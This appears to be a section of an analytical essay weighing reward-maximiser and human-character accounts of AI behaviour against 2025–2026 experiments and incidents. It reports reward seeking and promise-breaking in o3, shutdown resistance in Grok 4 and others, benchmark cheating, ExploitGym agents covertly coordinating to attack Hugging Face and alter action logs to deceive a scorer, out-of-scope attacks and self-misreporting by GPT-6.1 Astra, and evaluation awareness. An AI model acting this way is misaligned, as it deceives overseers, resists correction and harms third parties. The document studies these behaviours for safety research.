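None of these experiments directly tests whether a model aims at reward. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the scoring matches that intention. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models expected the grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs, to reward. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had access to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

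They began with matters of style that have no right answer. In Python, for example, one can build a list with a loop or with a single expression called a list comprehension. The experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
2. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
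3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

The documents described only what graders and leaders prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't copy the behaviour. The opposing preference was needed because models otherwise guessed one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

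Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and the leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four test settings. They then applied the method to o3. Its tendency to follow the grader over anyone else, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against EU law, its preference between the two changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

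A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task turned out to require that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
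|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early stage, the grader's supposed preference for finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the model would break its promise. At the late stage, it multiplied them by nearly 70. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading that the grader preferred finishing the task, so most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

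This is the best experimental support so far for the ideal-agent model. It predicts that behaviour will follow the grader even on trivial points and against the developers' wishes, whereas a decent assistant would keep its promise regardless of what the grader rewarded. Turner was right that the update rule doesn't require a network to represent reward, but in this run something like a representation of the grader gained influence as training went on.

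Further evidence came from two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The training thus affected behaviour well beyond editing tests, as one would expect if flawed scoring strengthens reward seeking at the expense of obedience.

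A human character could still produce these results, since a student drilled for years to pass exams may write whatever the examiner likes, even when the teacher would prefer something else. The experiments measured sensitivity to a grader's preferences in mostly short tasks. They did not show a model planning far ahead or trying to control the grader to secure future reward, as AIXI would. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose.

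Højmark and colleagues list other weaknesses. They had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, fine-tuning may change more than the intended belief, and the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run. Jose and Stastny's results with similar documents also call for caution, because their model professed a belief that didn't control how it generalised. But Højmark and colleagues measured what their models did, and a belief that the models only professed would not explain why the late version's promise-breaking fell from 87% to 9%.

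### Switching a model off in the middle of a task

In the theory of ideal agents, a reward maximiser has reason to avoid shutdown if it expects more reward from continuing to run. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, tested whether language models would avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message told them that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

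Both accounts of behaviour fit this result. An agent rewarded for solved problems would avoid an interruption, and so might a conscientious worker who had been given a task and no reason to abandon it. Telling the models to comply with shutdown was a better test of the two accounts. When the user did so, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer instruction, which specified that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the task, left Grok 4 at 67%. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

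Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models were confused about what the user wanted. When they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem, resistance to shutdown disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model and the old one would be wiped.

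The condition with the explanation about replacement is the most informative because it made the loss permanent. An agent protecting its future reward, or a character modelled on the frightened computers of science fiction, should have resisted more, but the models complied, as a cooperative employee might. A reward seeker that had learned in training that obedience scores well would also comply, so the result is stronger evidence against a drive for survival than against reward seeking.

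Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about catastrophes. Palisade's test used one task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from one model. These are fair objections to a forecast of disaster. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain Grok 4's behaviour, since it usually carried on after a fairly plain instruction to stop, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

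### Whether stated preferences work as goals

Omohundro expected capable machines to become more consistent in their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it preferred, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated each question in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice. They then fitted an average utility and a variance to each event. In their formula, the probability of choosing one event over another is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d$ is the first event's average utility minus the second's, $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances, and $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn the ratio into a probability. If $d$ is 1 and each variance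 is 0.5, then $s$ is also 1, and the language model should choose the event with the higher average utility about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle of preferences, like that of Omohundro's traveller between three cities. Fewer than 1% of sets of three events formed cycles in the largest models, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose by tossing coins. These models also picked the event with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

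This kind of consistency fits both accounts of behaviour. Omohundro predicted it for capable agents, but people who write texts also have fairly consistent preferences, and larger networks predict them better. Two other findings suggest that the models' preferences have a human origin. Larger models agreed more with one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. The models also valued delayed money much as people do, with its value falling steeply at first and then levelling off as the delay grew. This pattern can make people reverse a decision as the date approaches, which a consistent maximiser would avoid.

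Critics argue that forced choices create much of the preference they measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the value of lives in different countries. When the model could answer "no preference", it did so for every pair, while a scale without this option produced a ranking. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covered 24 models, between 48% and 100% of stated preferences were neutral when neutral answers were available. The forced choices must still follow some pattern, or they would form more cycles. But a nearly indifferent model might always break ties in the same direction, and that habit need not affect anything else it does.

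Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences matter outside the questionnaire. They measured the preferences of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

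Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it. Entries from prompts that described the writer as "world-class" won 61.2% against those from prompts that said "skilled". When the prize would go to something generally harmful, entries won only 40.5% against those with no stated cause, even with outright refusals excluded.

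If the fitted utilities were the trained models' goals, the ideal-agent model would predict that they would do better work for outcomes they preferred. It is consistent with the results only if the trained models doubted the sponsor's promise or cared mainly about something the questionnaire missed, such as a grader's approval. The human-character model better explains the effects of role and harmful causes. Its prediction for the main result is less clear, because a person might try harder for a favourite cause, but a professional writer might do equally good work for any client. Zhou and Ackerman draw the narrower, well-supported conclusion that consistent answers about preferred outcomes are not evidence that a model will work for them.

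Models also appear to choose goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how models and human participants chose what to practise. Telling the models to act like human participants made little difference, and the results held when the researchers replaced meaningful words with invented ones. On another such task, most models again differed from people, although Gemini 2.5 Pro showed biases similar to people's. A network can therefore write convincingly as a person without reproducing how people decide what to learn. This counts against a literal reading of the human-character model, but it doesn't show that these networks resemble AIXI.

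### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A capable agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, because it keeps pursuing the same thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, checked whether language models fail like this. They ran models on the same tasks at least 30 times, usually with different random choices of tokens, and divided the error into two parts:

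$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose a program written by a model scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. A model whose programs always fail has an error of 1, all of it from bias. A model whose programs pass 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.3, with $0.3^2 = 0.09$ from bias and 0.21 from variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 70% in this case.

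The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On these tasks, mistakes became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems often lead to longer attempts, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. Mistakes in the long attempts were still less consistent, although accuracy was almost the same. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

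In another experiment, researchers trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point. Their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The ideal-agent model fits these results poorly. AIXI always takes the same action given the same history, except when actions tie, so a system approaching it should make its remaining mistakes consistently. The human-character model allows for erratic mistakes, and in a survey that Hägele and colleagues report, people also rated more intelligent humans and organisations as less coherent. But a network can be erratic without imitating a human character. It samples each token at random, an odd choice affects the text that follows, and small deviations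 add up unless something corrects them. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, as expected.

A model can also score as more incoherent on this measure when it improves. With a single pass-or-fail test, the share of error from variance always equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 70% to 90% gets a higher incoherence score even though it fails a third as often. This complicates comparisons between stronger and weaker models, but it doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts with similar accuracy.

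A more serious limitation is that nearly all the tasks had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe training had rewarded the right thing. A wrong goal therefore had little chance to appear. They acknowledge that if the training objective is wrong, the bias it causes could come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The late o3 version's broken promises may be an example. If keeping the promise counts as correct and the runs count as attempts at one task, a model that breaks it 87% of the time has an error of 0.87, of which only 13% is variance and the rest is bias.

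## What frontier models have been observed to do

The tests on o3 could show what caused its behaviour because the researchers changed what the model expected its grader to reward and kept the task the same. Incident reports describe what a model did in particular circumstances, and often what it wrote while doing it, but they rarely include such a controlled comparison. However, they cover more capable models, some of which worked for days and reached real computer systems.

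### One model with three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, rates models by their time horizon (unrelated to the horizon in AIXI's formula). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade.

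| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The estimates differ so much because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that reveal most about the limits of its abilities. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems.

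The result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of measuring ability than about motives, since cheating alone doesn't show that a model seeks reward. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it partly reassuring that the misconduct was so open. OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But catching models that cheat openly is only weak evidence that a developer could catch one that hides its cheating well. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

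### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

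OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained extensive control of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Some 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not applied all its usual safeguards because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

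In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. But in August, Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated judge would check how they had obtained each flag. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, so they looked for a way to deceive this judge. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the reconstructed flags, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

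The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because the two motives overlapped and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, though it also describes agents that continued the attack because of what they believed about the grader.

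### How far the agents resembled reward maximisers

The agents' interest in the scorer fits the ideal-agent model well. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had argued that an advanced agent would try to find out what really produces its reward, and these agents put great effort into doing so. The most important similarity is that they treated the test's purpose as irrelevant once they had a theory of how it would be marked. Their mistake about the scorer doesn't count against the comparison, because AIXI can also have false beliefs about what brings reward.

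Some agents also weighed risks much as AIXI would. One had prepared to interfere with the scoring of its own task but abandoned the plan minutes before submitting its work, because it estimated that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, when agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

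The agents' willingness to help one another fits the idea of a score-maximising agent much less well. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. If an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, the experiment adds about three passes in total. An agent that maximises its own score would still refuse to run it. In the incident, some agents in similar positions agreed. One that still had a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that is likely to fail anyway loses little by making such a sacrifice, but doing so does nothing to raise its own score.

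A defender of the ideal-agent model could reply that the agents were maximising the group's total score, or that each might have expected similar agents to make the same choice, as in the theory by Meulemans and colleagues. That expectation could explain why agents with time left exchanged information, but an agent that ends its own run can't receive anything in return. In their written reasoning, the agents refer to altruism, fairness and keeping commitments. One agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, but another pressed it to keep its word, and the first appears to have gone ahead reluctantly.

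These agents also failed to protect their own continued operation, contrary to what Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect. Several agreed to experiments that they knew might end their runs, and at least one run ended immediately afterwards.

The agents also did not keep to a fixed goal. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after recognising it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. AIXI would treat such a message only as evidence about future reward. A person in a crowd might respond as the agent did, so the human-character model seems to fit better here. But OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. It is impossible to tell from this incident alone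 whether the agent had a human-like tendency to follow the group or a habit that its training had rewarded.

The agents do not appear to have written their reasoning for an audience, which makes it better evidence. They discussed cheating openly, and although many wanted to alter the records of their actions, they seemed uninterested in altering the records of their thoughts. Still, a model may leave out whatever actually drives its choice. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI systems to select and summarise passages, and warned that the result might give too favourable a picture of the agents' reasoning and deception, or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

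### What might have caused it

The strongest pattern in the incident is that most tasks discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed. Agents probably turned to cheating because they could find no honest solution and would not give up.

Agents with impossible tasks may also have worked longer, giving them more time to find the board, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The investigators' transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board or taken part in the attack, so they are of little help in explaining why most of the tens of thousands of agents did neither.

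OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also rose during the run. On Turner's account, a disposition should grow in this way whether or not the model represents reward. The pattern also resembles the grader's growing influence on o3.

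To establish the cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the rewarded cheating, or without the tasks involving other agents, and see whether its behaviour changed. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to try to trace misconduct to particular reinforcement-learning runs. The August investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

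### Refusals and ordinary use

Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left without taking part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private data set from a computer the group had broken into, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access.

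More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Many wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and some continued because the task was impossible and their peers were doing the same. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none tried. The agents' ethical objections are evidence that the models had learned human norms, but in most cases those norms didn't control what they did.

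Customers use these models under different conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Giving the model the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the incident itself, and it shows how strongly context can affect behaviour. On the human-character model, ChatGPT's instructions lead the system to act as a more careful assistant. A reward seeker might also behave better if it took them as a sign that it would be graded on caution.

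Even after a hundredfold reduction, some misbehaviour would remain. If a model misbehaved on one difficult task in 100 without these measures and one in 10,000 with them, a million such tasks would still produce about 100 cases. Incident reports would leave out the other 999,900 tasks. Carlsmith's point that successes should count as evidence applies here, because a list of failures doesn't show how common they are. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks in which agents handled such images.

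### What developers report about their own models

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, provide more systematic evidence of good behaviour. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4a*, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true, because if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

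Instructions also affect how often models cheat. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, another summary, reports that Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default and on 12.5% when told not to. The model was therefore sensitive to what the user wanted, but it did not always comply.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of its more capable Fable 5 as very low. In September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. These incidents changed a judgement that Anthropic had based on its own tests, which is a reason for caution about the earlier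 ratings.

A developer that assesses its own product has an interest in the result, and the models may be able to detect when they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish an evaluation from real use even when it didn't mention this. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 remarked on being tested more often than its recent predecessors, though one of the company's measures showed the opposite. A model that detects a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so its good results are weaker evidence than those of a model that couldn't tell. They are still some evidence, because bad behaviour in tests would give more cause for concern.

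### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises before the model's release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through code that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set.

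Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It continued some attacks even when the instructions allowed only listed targets. The institute noted that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation, which would make the attacks less alarming, but still counted them as failures to follow instructions.

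The comparison is more useful than an incident report because the different models were given similar exercises, but the rates depend on both willingness and ability to attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those attempts, it would complete an attack in 6% of runs. Astra could then reach 29% by attempting attacks equally often and succeeding almost every time. The published percentages are not enough to tell this apart from a change in motives.

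On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it described its own actions less accurately than its predecessor had. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access.

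The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain thinks it is still hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. An agent that maximised a score for finished work would show both changes, since it would treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. A model without any such goal would also show them if its training had rewarded persistence more reliably than restraint. OpenAI has not yet established which explanation is right, or whether some other fault in training was responsible.

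OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This is what the commenter on AIXI Labs expected developers to do when reward no longer reflects what they want. The training depends on graders that can find out what a model did. One of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was misreporting its own actions, so a grader that relied on those reports could reward the fault.
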